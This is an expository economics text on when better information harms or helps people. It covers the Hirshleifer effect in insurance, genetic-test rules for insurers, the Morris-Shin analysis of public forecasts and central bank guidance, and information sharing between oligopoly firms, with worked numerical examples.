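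Hirshleifer applied the same reasoning to discoveries. The usual argument for patents is that inventors receive too little of the benefit they create. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, with little success. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could also have profited by speculating on how the machine would change the prices of cotton and land. Such profits can lead people to spend more on research than its results are worth to society. But they can also be less than an inventor needs, because a person with little wealth can make only small bets and many other things affect the price of cotton. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that his argument weakens the case for patents but does not show that inventors need no protection.

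Disagreement makes the waste worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who is convinced his horse will win expects to make $90 by betting on it, which is not enough to pay for the race. But several owners, each convinced his own horse will win, would share the cost, although they cannot all be right.

### When the forecast helps the farmers

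The farmers could use the forecast only to refuse to trade. Suppose instead that the threatened farmer can harvest part of his crop before the hail arrives, but only if he hears the forecast. If he can save an amount *s*, each farmer's expected utility without insurance is half of 10 plus half the square root of *s*. When *s* is above about 17, this exceeds the 7.07 they would get with insurance, so the forecast benefits both farmers even though it destroys their insurance.

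The timing of the agreement also matters. If the farmers agree to share their crops before they hear the forecast, they divide 100 + *s* between them, so any saving is a gain. The table gives the certain amount that each farmer would value as much as his prospects before the forecast.

| Amount the threatened farmer can save | No forecast, with insurance | Forecast before the farmers can insure | Forecast after they have insured |
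|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 43.3 | 55 |
| 17.2 | 50 | 50 | 58.6 |
| 30 | 50 | 59.9 | 65 |

Sharing can weaken the threatened farmer's incentive to save his crop, because he keeps only half of what he rescues. A contract under which the lucky farmer pays a fixed 50 would avoid this, since the threatened farmer would keep everything he saved.

Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when news arrives. In that case, news that cannot improve production does neither good nor harm. The Hirshleifer effect therefore depends on news arriving before people trade, which he did not regard as the usual case. It matters most where people cannot insure early enough, or where the available contracts don't cover the risk.

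When markets reopen as news arrives, the effect of better information also depends on which contracts people can trade. *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981) finds that better information can help or hurt if people can trade only futures that promise delivery whatever happens, but is almost surely beneficial if they can also trade options.

*Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information* (Eckwert and Zilcha, 2003) treats the value of information as the balance of two effects. The Blackwell effect is the gain from better decisions, such as harvesting early. The Hirshleifer effect is the loss of opportunities to share risk. In the farmers' example, the gain equals the loss when the threatened farmer can save about 17.

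### How general the loss is

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, found a broad class of economies in which better information makes everyone worse off. People in these economies share risk in competitive markets, and each economy has a representative agent, a hypothetical person who owns all the wealth and whose demand for consumption in each state equals the whole economy's. The farmers' economy has a representative agent because the farmers have the same square-root utility, so their total demand depends on their combined wealth and not on how they divide it.

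An economist who judged the forecast by its effect on a representative agent would miss the whole loss. That agent would own both farms and have a crop of 100 whichever field the hail hit, so the forecast would make no difference to her. Schlee shows that, in general, each real person dislikes the information while the representative agent is indifferent to it. He warns that representative-agent models may also be seriously misleading about the value of information in economies with production, even if they predict other things well.

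People can share risk without formal insurance. Before the forecast, each farmer could sell half of his field to the other, so that each would own half of whatever survived. After the forecast, nobody would buy the doomed field. Gaballo and Ordonez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, call this market insurance and compare it with self-insurance, in which people use information to reduce their own losses. Public information strengthens self-insurance and weakens market insurance. They work out when market insurance is the better of the two, and find that public information is then undesirable even if it is free and precise. Even without public information, people provide too little market insurance because they ignore how their own trading benefits others through the wider economy.

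### When people already know something privately

In the farmers' example, nobody knows anything about the outcome before the forecast. *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) shows that public information can improve insurance when people already have good private information and nobody can force them to keep their promises.

In the model, countries with high incomes this year support countries with low incomes, in return for support when their own incomes fall. A country can leave the arrangement at any time, but must then live on its own income for good. The country most tempted to leave has a high income now and privately expects another next year. In the simplest version of the model, the contract cannot treat this country differently from other high-income countries, so the contribution required from all of them must be small enough to keep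 the most tempted ones in.

A public forecast allows contributions under the contract to vary by country. Suppose high and low incomes are equally likely, and a country's private signal that next year will be good is right 90% of the time. If a public forecast is right 70% of the time, a good one raises the chance of a high income from 90% to 95%, while a bad one lowers it to 79%. The bad forecast therefore reduces the temptation to leave by more than the good one increases it. The contract can then set much higher contributions for countries with bad forecasts and only slightly lower ones for those with good forecasts, so more income reaches the countries that need it.

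If the private signal is worthless, the public forecast moves the chance of a high income from 50% to either 70% or 30%. A good forecast then raises the temptation to leave by as much as a bad one lowers it, but the concessions take more income than the extra contributions provide. This is because countries with good forecasts already consume more, so raising their utility by the same amount takes more income. Public information therefore reduces risk-sharing, as Hirshleifer's argument implies. Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that public information instead increases risk-sharing once private signals are precise enough, provided that the temptation to leave limits risk-sharing without preventing it entirely. In their numerical illustration, the two effects cancel when the private signal is right about 70% of the time.

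The evidence from real countries is less direct. Among 70 countries, Denderski and Stoltenberg find that those with medium-quality public data share less risk than those with either poor or good data. They attribute this pattern mainly to differences in secrecy, although taken alone it would suggest that improving poor data can do harm. In their model, better public data improves risk-sharing in every group, and countries would gain ten times as much from releasing what they know about their own economies as from better forecasts by the International Monetary Fund. But nobody can observe how much a government privately knows. Denderski and Stoltenberg infer it by choosing the value at which their model reproduces the observed risk-sharing, so these conclusions depend on the model being right.

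### Genetic tests and insurance

A genetic test can predict a disease decades before any symptoms. If insurers can use the result, a person who tests positive may find cover expensive or unavailable, like the farmer named in the forecast. If they cannot, only the customer knows the risk, and such private knowledge can stop trade, as in the example of the seller and buyer of the uninspected item.

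Several governments have restricted what information insurers may use. Australia banned the use of genetic test results in life insurance from 8 October 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that life insurers may not ask for genetic test results, or whether a person or a relative has taken a test. They also cannot refuse a claim because a customer did not disclose a result. An earlier industry moratorium had allowed insurers to ask for results from people who wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover, and a 2023 Monash University report found the moratorium inadequate.

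The ban does not recreate a market in which nobody has taken a test. Insurers can still consider a customer's diagnosed disease, even if the diagnosis relied on a genetic test, and the law does not protect the name of a disease diagnosed in a relative. Customers can also volunteer a result, which an insurer may use with their written consent if it does not count against them. Someone whose mother had an inherited disease can therefore show that they did not inherit the gene. But if insurers lower the price for people with good results, they may have to raise it for everyone else.

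In the United States, the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) covers group health plans and employment, as the California Assembly's *AB 1798* analysis notes, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. California extended its own protections on 30 September 2026, when AB 1798, a bill on life and disability insurance, became law. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1798* (2026) analysis describes a version of the bill that would stop these insurers from requesting genetic information, using test results or considering a person's decisions about testing.

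Such laws do not always cover newer tests. Blood tests and scans can now detect biological signs of Alzheimer's disease in people without symptoms. In Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), the bioethicist Emily Largent explains that GINA does not apply to these biomarkers, while disability law generally presumes that a person already has symptoms. People who test positive but are still well therefore have the least protection, and may lose the chance to buy long-term care insurance.

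Whether a ban helps depends partly on how many people are at high risk. Suppose everyone has savings of 100 and the same square-root utility as the farmers, and long-term care would use up all the savings. People with a certain gene variant need care with probability 60%, and everyone else with probability 10%. Insurers sell only full cover and charge their average cost per policy. People at low risk will pay up to 19 for a policy, and people at high risk up to 84. The table shows the guaranteed amount of money that a person would consider as good as her prospects before she knows whether she has the variant.

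| | 10% have the variant | 20% have the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the test | 85 | 80 |
| Everyone takes it, and insurers use the results | 84.1 | 78.4 |
| Everyone takes it, and insurers cannot use the results | 85 | 71.7 |

If 10% of people have the variant, a single price of 15 covers the insurers' costs. Everyone buys, and the ban removes the Hirshleifer effect completely. If 20% have it, the single price must be 20, which is more than people at low risk will pay, so they drop out and the price rises to 60 for those who remain. This is adverse selection, in which the buyers are those who know they are likely to claim. The ban then leaves people worse off than if insurers could see the results. The outcome switches from the first case to the second when 18% of people have the variant.

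Public information can improve insurance when customers would otherwise know their risks and insurers wouldn't, as in Denderski and Stoltenberg's model. The example exaggerates the danger because it assumes that everyone takes the test and that insurers cannot offer partial cover.

Insurers oppose further restrictions on assessing risk. In *Restricting Underwriting Could Cost California Taxpayers Billions*, the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade body, argues that these would push people out of private cover and onto public programmes. In the example, low-risk people do give up their cover when 20% have the variant, but not when 10% do.

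Allowing insurers to use test results may also discourage people from getting tested. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* cites research showing that fear of insurance discrimination deterred individuals and families from testing. Someone who avoids a test to protect her insurance may miss the chance to prevent or treat a disease, just as a farmer without a forecast cannot harvest early.

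Buying insurance before taking the test would preserve both benefits, as it does for the farmers who sign before the forecast. This works only for people who know about the problem before testing and can afford cover then. Largent notes that some people learn only after a biomarker test that the law may not protect their results as they expected.

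## Public announcements that people follow too closely

Accurate forecasts harmed the fishers and the farmers. An inaccurate forecast can also do harm if people follow it more closely than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that even fully rational people will follow it too closely when they want their actions to match both the facts and what others do.

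Their model draws on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. To win, an entrant has to guess what the others will pick, and the others are all doing the same.

### Forecasters with a shared bonus pool

Suppose that thousands of forecasters each publish a figure for next year's inflation. Their clients want accuracy, but the forecasters also share a fixed bonus pool that pays more to those whose figures are close to everyone else's. A larger bonus for one forecaster therefore means smaller bonuses for others. Each forecaster puts a weight *r* on matching the others and 1 − *r* on matching the true rate. Her best forecast is 1 − *r* times her estimate of inflation plus *r* times her estimate of the average forecast. The forecasts are strategic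 complements, meaning that each forecaster wants to raise hers when the others raise theirs.

Every forecaster sees a public signal, which is the central bank's forecast, and has a private signal, which is her own estimate. The errors in all these signals are independent and follow bell curves. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β.

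If a forecaster cared only about accuracy, she would give her private estimate a weight of β/(α + β). Suppose instead that all the others give theirs a weight of *k*, and the public forecast the rest. Their private errors cancel out, so the average forecast is *k* times the true rate plus 1 − *k* times the public forecast. Her own best weight is then (1 − *r* + *rk*) × β/(α + β). In equilibrium this must equal *k*, which gives

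*k* = β(1 − *r*) / [α + β(1 − *r*)].

Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium. The forecasters treat their private estimates as if the precision were β(1 − *r*) instead of β.

Bonuses cancel out across the group, so society's loss is just the average squared error of the forecasts. The private error contributes *k*²/β and the public error (1 − *k*)²/α, which add up to

expected loss = [α + β(1 − *r*)²] / [α + β(1 − *r*)]².

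The table gives the results for *r* = 0.75 and β = 16. At this β, the typical miss of a private estimate (the standard deviation of its error) is a quarter of a percentage point.

| Public precision α | Typical miss of the public forecast | Weight it deserves on accuracy alone | Weight it gets | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | – | 0% | 0% | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 11% | 33% | 0.0833 |
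| 8 | 0.35 | 33% | 67% | 0.0625 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 50% | 80% | 0.0425 |

A public forecast with precision 2 raises the loss by a third. If the forecasters gave it only the 11% weight its precision justifies, the loss would fall to 0.0556, so the harm comes entirely from the extra weight. A public forecast raises the loss if its precision is below 8 and lowers it if its precision is above 8. This is the reverse of the lake example, where the fishers could safely ignore a poor forecast but a good one ruined them.

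Forecasters give the public forecast extra weight because they are guessing about each other's guesses. Suppose the public forecast of inflation is 2%, with precision 2, and one forecaster's private estimate is 3%. Her best estimate of inflation is 2.89%. The others have also seen the 2%, so she expects their average estimate to be 2.79%, and she expects them to predict an average of 2.70%. Each further step moves closer to the public figure, and she ends up publishing 2.67%.

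Averaging many forecasts largely cancels out independent private errors, but not the error in a public forecast, because everyone shares it. The average of thousands of independent forecasts would be almost exactly right without a public forecast. It typically misses by 0.24 points when there is a public forecast of precision 2. Morris and Shin point out that relying too heavily on the public forecast does even more damage if society cares about the average, though they call their example of this simplistic because private errors are partly shared in practice.

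A more precise public forecast always helps if the forecasters have no private estimates or if *r* is one half or less. Better private information always helps in this model, but over-reliance on the public signal makes it less worth paying for. Morris and Shin mention that Australia began publishing its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because officials thought that noise in the monthly figures was unsettling financial markets.

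### How poor the public signal has to be

Many readers, including *The Economist*, took the result as a warning against central bank transparency. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, used the same model to argue the opposite. A small increase in public precision does harm only if α is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) times β. That multiple is at most one eighth, when *r* is 0.75, so harm requires the public forecast's typical error to be more than about 2.8 times that of a single private forecaster. In the example, the limit is a precision of 2, where the loss peaks. Svensson thought such a large error extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data and analysis than any private forecaster. He cited work by Christina and David Romer showing that the Federal Reserve's forecasts had been more accurate than private ones.

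A central bank might also ask whether to publish anything at all. Publishing is better than silence if α is above (2*r* − 1) times β, which is 8 in the example. Since *r* is below 1, a public signal as precise as a private one always meets this condition. Svensson added that complete silence is never really possible, because some public information always exists. If α is already 2 or more, making the public forecast more precise always helps, even if people would have been better off without one.

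Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply with the same title. They noted that public information can still need to be quite precise to be worth publishing when people care mostly about matching each other. At *r* = 0.95, for example, public precision must be at least 90% of private precision.

Their other point is stronger. The original model assumes that all errors are independent, which is false when people share a mistaken conventional wisdom. They consider two people with *r* = 0.5 whose private estimates partly share an error. The central bank has one source that contains the shared error and another that doesn't. It can announce its best estimate, which combines the two, or a less precise one based only on the source without the shared error. If the shared error is twice as strong in the bank's source as in the private estimates, the best estimate is twice as precise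 as the other. Yet announcing it leaves people with an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the less precise estimate. This happens even though the public signal is as precise as the private ones, so meeting Svensson's condition doesn't rule out harm. But if the shared error is equally strong in the bank's source and the private estimates, which Svensson considers the sensible benchmark, announcing the best estimate lowers the average squared error to 0.20.

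James and Lawler (2007) changed a different assumption by letting the central bank both announce its information and use it directly to set policy. They find that disclosure is always undesirable in that case.

The dispute over precision therefore doesn't change the mathematics of the original result, but the result is a weak argument against publishing official forecasts unless the official and private errors have a common source.

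### Whether agreement is worth anything to society

With the bonus pool, agreement has no value to society because one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Suppose instead that there is no bonus pool, but clients find conflicting forecasts confusing, so each forecaster loses business in proportion to the average squared distance between her figure and the others'. Her incentives are the same as before, so she publishes the same forecast. But disagreement now causes a loss to society, and the average loss, counting both errors and disagreement, falls from 0.109 with no public forecast to 0.0625 when α is 2, and to 0.026 when α is 8. The weak forecast that did harm with the bonus pool now removes over 40% of the loss.

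*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) turns this contrast into a general criterion. The equilibrium degree of coordination is the amount by which a person's best action rises when she expects the average action to rise by one unit. In both versions of the example it is *r*, or 0.75. The socially optimal degree is the one a planner would choose if he could tell people how to use their information but could not pass it between them. It is 0 with the bonus pool and about 0.86 when disagreement is a real cost.

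Angeletos and Pavan study cases in which people would do what is best for society if everyone knew the state. They prove that when actions in these cases are complements, public information can do harm only if people coordinate more than is optimal. If people coordinate too little, more precise public information always helps, but more precise private information may not. When actions are substitutes, meaning people want to act differently from one another, the corresponding risk is that they rely too much on private information.

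In their investment example, public information helps even though it can make investment more volatile. Each investor's return in a new industry rises with total investment, so investors rely heavily on public news, and errors in that news move total investment, much as in the forecasters' case. But each investor ignores the benefit that her investment brings to others, and the optimal degree of coordination is twice the actual one. Public information often helps in models of firms that set prices too, because price dispersion itself lowers welfare.

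The criterion needs an extra condition when people would make the wrong choice even if they knew everything. Suppose a tax break raises the private return on investment, but 80% of the increase comes at other people's expense, and no investor is trying to match what others do. Investors who know how large the tax break is will invest more, because they count the whole increase as a gain. Only a fifth of it is a gain to society, which doesn't cover the rising cost of the extra investment. It would be better if nobody knew about the tax break. Angeletos and Pavan show that in an economy like this, both public and private information about the distortion do harm whenever more than half of the private gain comes at others' expense.

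All these results assume that losses grow with the square of the error and that signals follow bell curves. Knowing how much agreement is worth in a real market is a harder problem. Morris and Shin's model includes a term that makes agreement worthless. Angeletos and Pavan call that term ad hoc and say that how to give Keynes's competition a proper economic foundation is still an open question.

### How far people lean on a public signal in the laboratory

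Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested a two-player version with 288 participants, mostly students, in Strasbourg. In each round, a computer picked a hidden number between 50 and 450 and paired the players at random. Each pair saw a shared public signal, and each player also saw a private one. Every signal was within 10 of the hidden number, and all were equally precise. Each player then chose a number. Her earnings fell with its squared distance from the hidden number, its squared distance from her partner's number, or a mixture of the two.

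The table shows the average weight that players gave the public signal in the 12 standard sessions. The figures come from the second half of the rounds, except at *r* = 0, which had only five rounds.

| Weight *r* on matching the partner | Predicted weight on the public signal | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

Players leaned towards the public signal, and more so when matching mattered more, but much less than predicted. At *r* = 0.5, they showed no trend towards equilibrium over 30 rounds. In six control sessions with the tasks in a different order, the weight at *r* = 0.5 was 0.54. Even when only matching counted, and both players could have matched perfectly by copying the public signal, they still gave some weight to their private signals.

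Cornand and Heinemann suggest that people follow the chain of guesses for only one or two steps. A first-level player makes her best estimate of the hidden number, and a second-level player responds as if her partner were at the first level. Cornand and Heinemann calculate that a more precise public signal always helps in Morris and Shin's model if everyone reasons at the second level. In the inflation example, second-level forecasters would put a weight of 19% instead of 33% on a public forecast of precision 2, and the loss would fall slightly, from 0.0625 to 0.0586. Players' stated beliefs also suggest that they underestimated how much the public signal revealed about their partner's beliefs, which would be another cause.

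The experiment measured how people weigh two equally good signals. It did not test whether a poor public signal makes a group worse off. Professional traders may also carry the reasoning further than students do.

### Central banks that announce less

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the US Federal Reserve in May 2026, thinks markets depend too much on its guidance. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, reports that the Fed cut the statement on its June interest-rate decision to 132 words, from 341 in April, and removed all hints about its next moves. The S&P 500 share index fell 1.2% that day, but it is unclear from one day's trading how much of the fall was due to the reduced guidance rather than the decision itself. Analysts warned of larger swings and somewhat higher borrowing costs, although one estimated that mortgage rates would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

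Morris and Shin's original argument gives little support for this cut. They noted that a central bank knows its own intentions very well, so its announcements about them are precise, but that its judgement is less reliable on matters such as the right level of share prices. In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong raised a worry that fits Warsh's case better. A central bank watches markets to learn about the economy, and if traders merely repeat its guidance, it learns nothing new from them.

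Newer research finds that market reactions can be a reason for central banks to be vague. Lakdawala, Seo and Shim (2026), in *On the optimal precision of central bank communication*, argue that clearer guidance makes bond prices respond more strongly to news about future rates, which changes the wealth, and so the spending, of households that hold bonds. They found that markets reacted more strongly to Fed announcements from 1994 to 2025 when the guidance was more precise. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) quotes Lakdawala's advice to judge which kind of uncertainty matters most. Precise guidance helps when people are unsure whether a rate change is temporary, but can backfire when they are unsure where rates will go over several years.

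In Morris and Shin's model, traders know exactly how precise the public signal is. Gáti and Handlan (2026), in *Messaging to a public with its own view on central bank confidence*, drop that assumption. In their model, traders judge a central bank's confidence by its past record. If they overestimate its confidence, they overreact to its announcements, so the bank should be deliberately vague. It should be more precise if they underestimate its confidence. Gáti and Handlan tested this on the alternative draft statements that Fed staff prepare before each meeting. As the model predicts, the drafts were more precise when the Fed was more confident or when its reputation for confidence was lower, but reputation affected their precision less than it should have under the model.

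A Fed chair acting alone cannot set the precision of public information. Campbell (2026) found in *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits* that other Fed officials have spoken more and more often over the last few decades.

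## Competing firms that share what they know about demand and costs

Morris and Shin's forecasters wanted to match each other, but firms that sell to the same customers may want to match their rivals or do the opposite, depending on how they compete. Economists use two standard models of an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price, and customers decide how much to buy from each.

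The quantities that competing firms produce are usually strategic substitutes. A firm that expects its rival to produce more wants to produce less, because the rival's output pushes the price down. Their prices are usually strategic complements, since a firm can charge more if its rival does. This difference can determine whether a firm gains or loses by telling a rival what it knows about demand.

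### A demand shock that only one firm sees

Two firms make the same good at no cost. The price is 12 plus a demand shock, minus their total output. The shock is +6 or −6 with equal probability. Firm 1 sees it before choosing its output, and firm 2 knows that firm 1 does.

Each firm's best output is half of what the price would be if that firm produced nothing. For firm 1, that is (12 + shock − firm 2's output) / 2. Firm 2 has to use averages, so its best output is (12 − firm 1's average output) / 2. In equilibrium, firm 2 makes 4 units, while firm 1 makes 7 when demand is strong and 1 when it is weak. The price is also 7 or 1. Firm 1 earns 49 or 1, an average of 25, and firm 2 earns 28 or 4, an average of 16.

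If firm 1 shares what it knows, each firm produces one third of the sum of 12 and the shock, which is 6 or 2 units. The price is also 6 or 2, so each firm earns 36 or 4, an average of 20. Firm 1 loses 5 by sharing and firm 2 gains only 4, so firm 2's gain is too small to compensate firm 1.

Consumer surplus is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did pay. Here it equals half the square of total output. Sharing changes total output from 11 or 5 to 12 or 4, which raises average consumer surplus from 36.5 to 40.

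Now suppose the firms sell competing brands and set prices. Each firm's sales are 12 plus the same shock, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. Its best price is half the sum of 12, the shock and half its rival's price. If only firm 1 knows the shock, firm 2 charges 8, while firm 1 charges 11 when the shock is high and 5 when it is low. Firm 1's unit sales equal its price, so it earns 121 or 25. Firm 2 sells 15.5 or 0.5 units and earns 124 or 4. If both know the shock, each charges 12 or 4, sells the same number of units, and earns 144 or 16. With these demand curves, consumer surplus is two-thirds of (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + *q*₁*q*₂), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two firms' sales.

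| Average result | Quantities, only firm 1 knows | Quantities, both know | Prices, only firm 1 knows | Prices, both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's profit | 25 | 20 | 73 | 80 |
| Firm 2's profit | 16 | 20 | 64 | 80 |
| Consumer surplus | 36.5 | 40 | 186.5 | 160 |
| Total | 77.5 | 80 | 323.5 | 320 |

Sharing helps firm 2 in both markets because it can adapt to demand. Every other effect has opposite signs in the two markets. Firm 2's behaviour affects firm 1 most when demand is strong, because firm 1 then sells the most at the best price. If firm 2 learns that demand is strong, it raises its output from 4 to 6 in the first market, which lowers firm 1's profit by 13. In the second market it raises its price from 8 to 12, which increases firm 1's profit by 23. If firm 2 learns that demand is weak, its reaction raises firm 1's profit by only 3 in the first market and lowers it by only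 9 in the second.

Sharing leaves average output and average prices unchanged in both markets, so it affects buyers only by changing when sales occur. When the firms choose quantities, sharing moves output towards periods of strong demand, when buyers value it most. When they set prices, firm 2 charges a fixed price of 8 without sharing, which is a bargain when demand is strong. Sharing removes that bargain, so total sales fall from 26.5 to 24 when demand is strong and rise from 5.5 to 8 when it is weak. Angeletos and Pavan's criterion needs its extra condition here because the firms would charge too much even if both knew everything.

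### News about one firm's costs

The pattern changes again if firm 1's information is about its own costs. Suppose demand is constant, firm 2's cost is always 6 per unit, and firm 1's is 0 or 12 with equal probability. In the first market, the price is 18 minus total output. In the second, each firm's sales are 15 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If firm 1 keeps its cost private, both firms earn the same average profits as before.

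If the firms choose quantities and firm 2 learns that firm 1's cost is low, it expects firm 1 to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output from 4 to 2. Firm 1 then earns 64 instead of 49. If firm 2 learns that the cost is high, it expands to 6 and firm 1 stops producing, but firm 1 loses only the 1 it was earning. Total profit rises so much because sharing also moves production to whichever firm has lower costs.

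If the firms set prices, firm 2 cuts its price from 14 to 13.2 when it learns that firm 1's cost is low. This cut hurts firm 1 just when its profit margin is widest. The table shows how each average changes when firm 1 shares its information.

| What firm 1 shares | What the firms choose | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common demand | Quantities | −5 | +4 | +3.5 | +2.5 |
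| Common demand | Prices | +7 | +16 | −26.5 | −3.5 |
| Its own cost | Quantities | +7 | +4 | −2.5 | +8.5 |
| Its own cost | Prices | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

In *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, Darrough (1993) analysed all four cases in a more general duopoly and found the same signs for firm 1. Firms would commit in advance to sharing demand information if they compete on price, and cost information if they compete on quantity, but not in the other two cases.

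### From special cases to a general theory

Economists reached these results one model at a time. In 1982, William Novshek and Hugo Sonnenschein studied firms that choose quantities when demand is uncertain, and found that the firms are indifferent to pooling their information. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, traced this result to their simplifying assumption that each firm believes its rivals' data are identical to its own, which makes sense only if the data contain no errors.

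Clarke did not use the shortcut and found that pooling never benefits every firm if they sell the same good and go on competing. Suppose the demand shock in the first example follows a bell curve with a variance of 36, and each firm estimates the shock with an independent error of the same variance. Pooling the estimates makes both firms better informed, yet each firm's expected profit falls from 18.88 to 18.67. A firm with much worse data than its rivals can gain from pooling, but then the rivals refuse to pool.

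Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, let each firm choose how much of its demand signal to reveal, and found that in the only equilibrium no firm reveals anything. Vives (1984) had compared quantity and price competition under uncertain demand, and Gal-Or (1986) did the same for uncertain costs. Li (1985) and Shapiro (1986) found that sharing is profitable when quantity-setting firms know their own costs exactly.

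*A general model of information sharing in oligopoly* (Raith 1993, the working paper behind a 1996 article) includes almost all of these models as special cases. Currarini and Feri explain in their survey, *Information sharing in oligopoly*, that a firm's disclosure has two effects in Raith's model. It can inform rivals about their own profits, which helps the disclosing firm if the firms' actions are complements and hurts it if they are substitutes. It can also inform rivals about the disclosing firm's profits, which always helps that firm.

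News of a common demand shock has both effects. If the firms choose quantities, the harm from the first outweighs the benefit of the second. News about one firm's own cost has only the second effect, as does news about demand for one firm's brand that reveals nothing about demand for the others. The effects therefore depend on how much the news tells rivals about their own business, not on whether it concerns demand or costs. The profit formula in the survey does not cover price competition with private costs, where a firm's cost also affects how much it gains from a higher rival price.

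### Sharing as a prisoner's dilemma

Firms may refuse to share information even when sharing would benefit them all. Currarini and Feri distinguish a firm's decision to disclose on its own from a contract under which firms receive others' information only if they provide theirs. When firms compete on quantity and face a common demand shock, a firm that decides alone always does best to conceal. But a contract to pool everything is profitable if the products are different enough. With *n* firms, this holds when a unit of one rival's output lowers a firm's price by less than 2/(*n* + 1) times as much as a unit of its own. The limit is two-thirds for two firms and under a fifth for ten.

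The two firms still have noisy demand estimates, but each unit the rival makes now lowers a firm's price by only half as much as a unit the firm makes itself. The table gives their expected profits, with the row firm's first.

| | Other conceals | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Conceal | 26.6, 26.6 | 27.4, 25.9 |
| Share | 25.9, 27.4 | 26.9, 26.9 |

Both firms therefore conceal their information, and each earns 26.6 instead of the 26.9 it would earn if both disclosed. Unlike the fishers, who needed a ban on sonar, these firms need a rule that requires them to disclose, which would also raise consumer surplus from 39.0 to 40.3. This is why Darrough thinks mandatory financial disclosure can benefit both firms and their customers in this kind of market.

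Sharing information between two firms can be profitable even where industry-wide sharing is not. If two firms out of many exchange their demand estimates, and the errors in all the firms' estimates are partly correlated, the exchange helps the pair predict what the other firms believe and will do. The other firms learn nothing, so they cannot respond. Currarini and Feri find that such bilateral agreements can make some sharing profitable even if every firm sells the same product.

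### Committing in advance or deciding afterwards

So far, each firm has chosen whether to share its information before seeing it. Trade associations that collect members' data work this way, as do accounting rules. A firm that decides after seeing its information faces a different choice, because rivals may infer something from its silence.

In the first example, firm 1 knows whether demand is strong or weak. Suppose it can also prove what it knows. If demand is weak, it will share the proof, because firm 2 then cuts its output and firm 1 earns 4 instead of 1. If demand is strong, firm 1 would like to stay silent and earn 49. But firm 2 knows that firm 1 would have disclosed weak demand, so it takes silence to mean strong demand and makes 6 units, and firm 1 earns 36. Firm 1's average profit is 20, the same as if it had promised to share everything, although it would have preferred a binding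 promise to share nothing.

Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in 1981 for sellers and firms that want to look good to buyers or investors. Darrough finds that unravelling reveals nearly all demand information when firms compete on quantity. When they compete on price, they can hide their costs more successfully, and disclosure is rare if the products are close substitutes.

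Unravelling also requires others to be sure that the firm has information. Suppose firm 2 thinks there is only an even chance that firm 1 has seen the shock. Firm 1 may then be silent because it hasn't seen it, so firm 2 produces 4.67 units instead of 6. If firm 1 knows demand is strong, it can now earn 44.4 by staying silent. But firm 2's suspicion hurts firm 1 when it doesn't know demand, because it earns 13.4 instead of the 16 it would earn if firm 2 believed it was uninformed.

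Many business claims are hard to prove. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) considers price-setting firms that report private information to a mediator without evidence. Reports about costs cannot convey anything. Every firm wants its rivals to charge more, and a low-cost firm wants this most because it earns more on each extra customer. A low-cost firm would therefore copy any report that led rivals to raise prices. Reports about a firm's own demand can be informative, because a firm with high demand gains more from high rival prices than one with low demand.

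### Disclosing investment in research

In these examples, firms learn their costs by chance. In practice, they can spend money to lower them, and a firm that discloses its spending may change how much both firms invest. *Duopoly firms' decisions on disclosing their R&D investment information*, by Baik and Kim (2025), asks whether two firms would commit in advance to revealing what they spend on research and development. According to Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Baik and Kim find that both commit to transparency, whether they compete on quantity or on price. (Revealing progress in research raises separate problems, since a rival may respond by speeding up or giving up.)

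Jiang and Xiong (2025), in *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information*, reach a similar conclusion about costs that firms can invest to reduce. Firms disclose these costs under both kinds of competition, but under quantity competition disclosure leaves both firms worse off.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the price is 18 minus total output and each firm starts with a cost of 6 per unit, which it can cut by *x* if it spends *x*². If the rival can't see the investment, a small cut gains the firm only the saving on each unit it makes. If the rival can see it, the rival also produces less, which makes the cut worth a third more, so the firm invests more.

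| | Other hides its investment | Other discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 17.3, 17.3 | 12, 20 |
| Disclose | 20, 12 | 14.7, 14.7 |

Each firm discloses to make its rival back down. When both disclose, neither backs down much, and both have spent too much on cutting costs. The higher output raises consumer surplus from 46.1 to 52.9.

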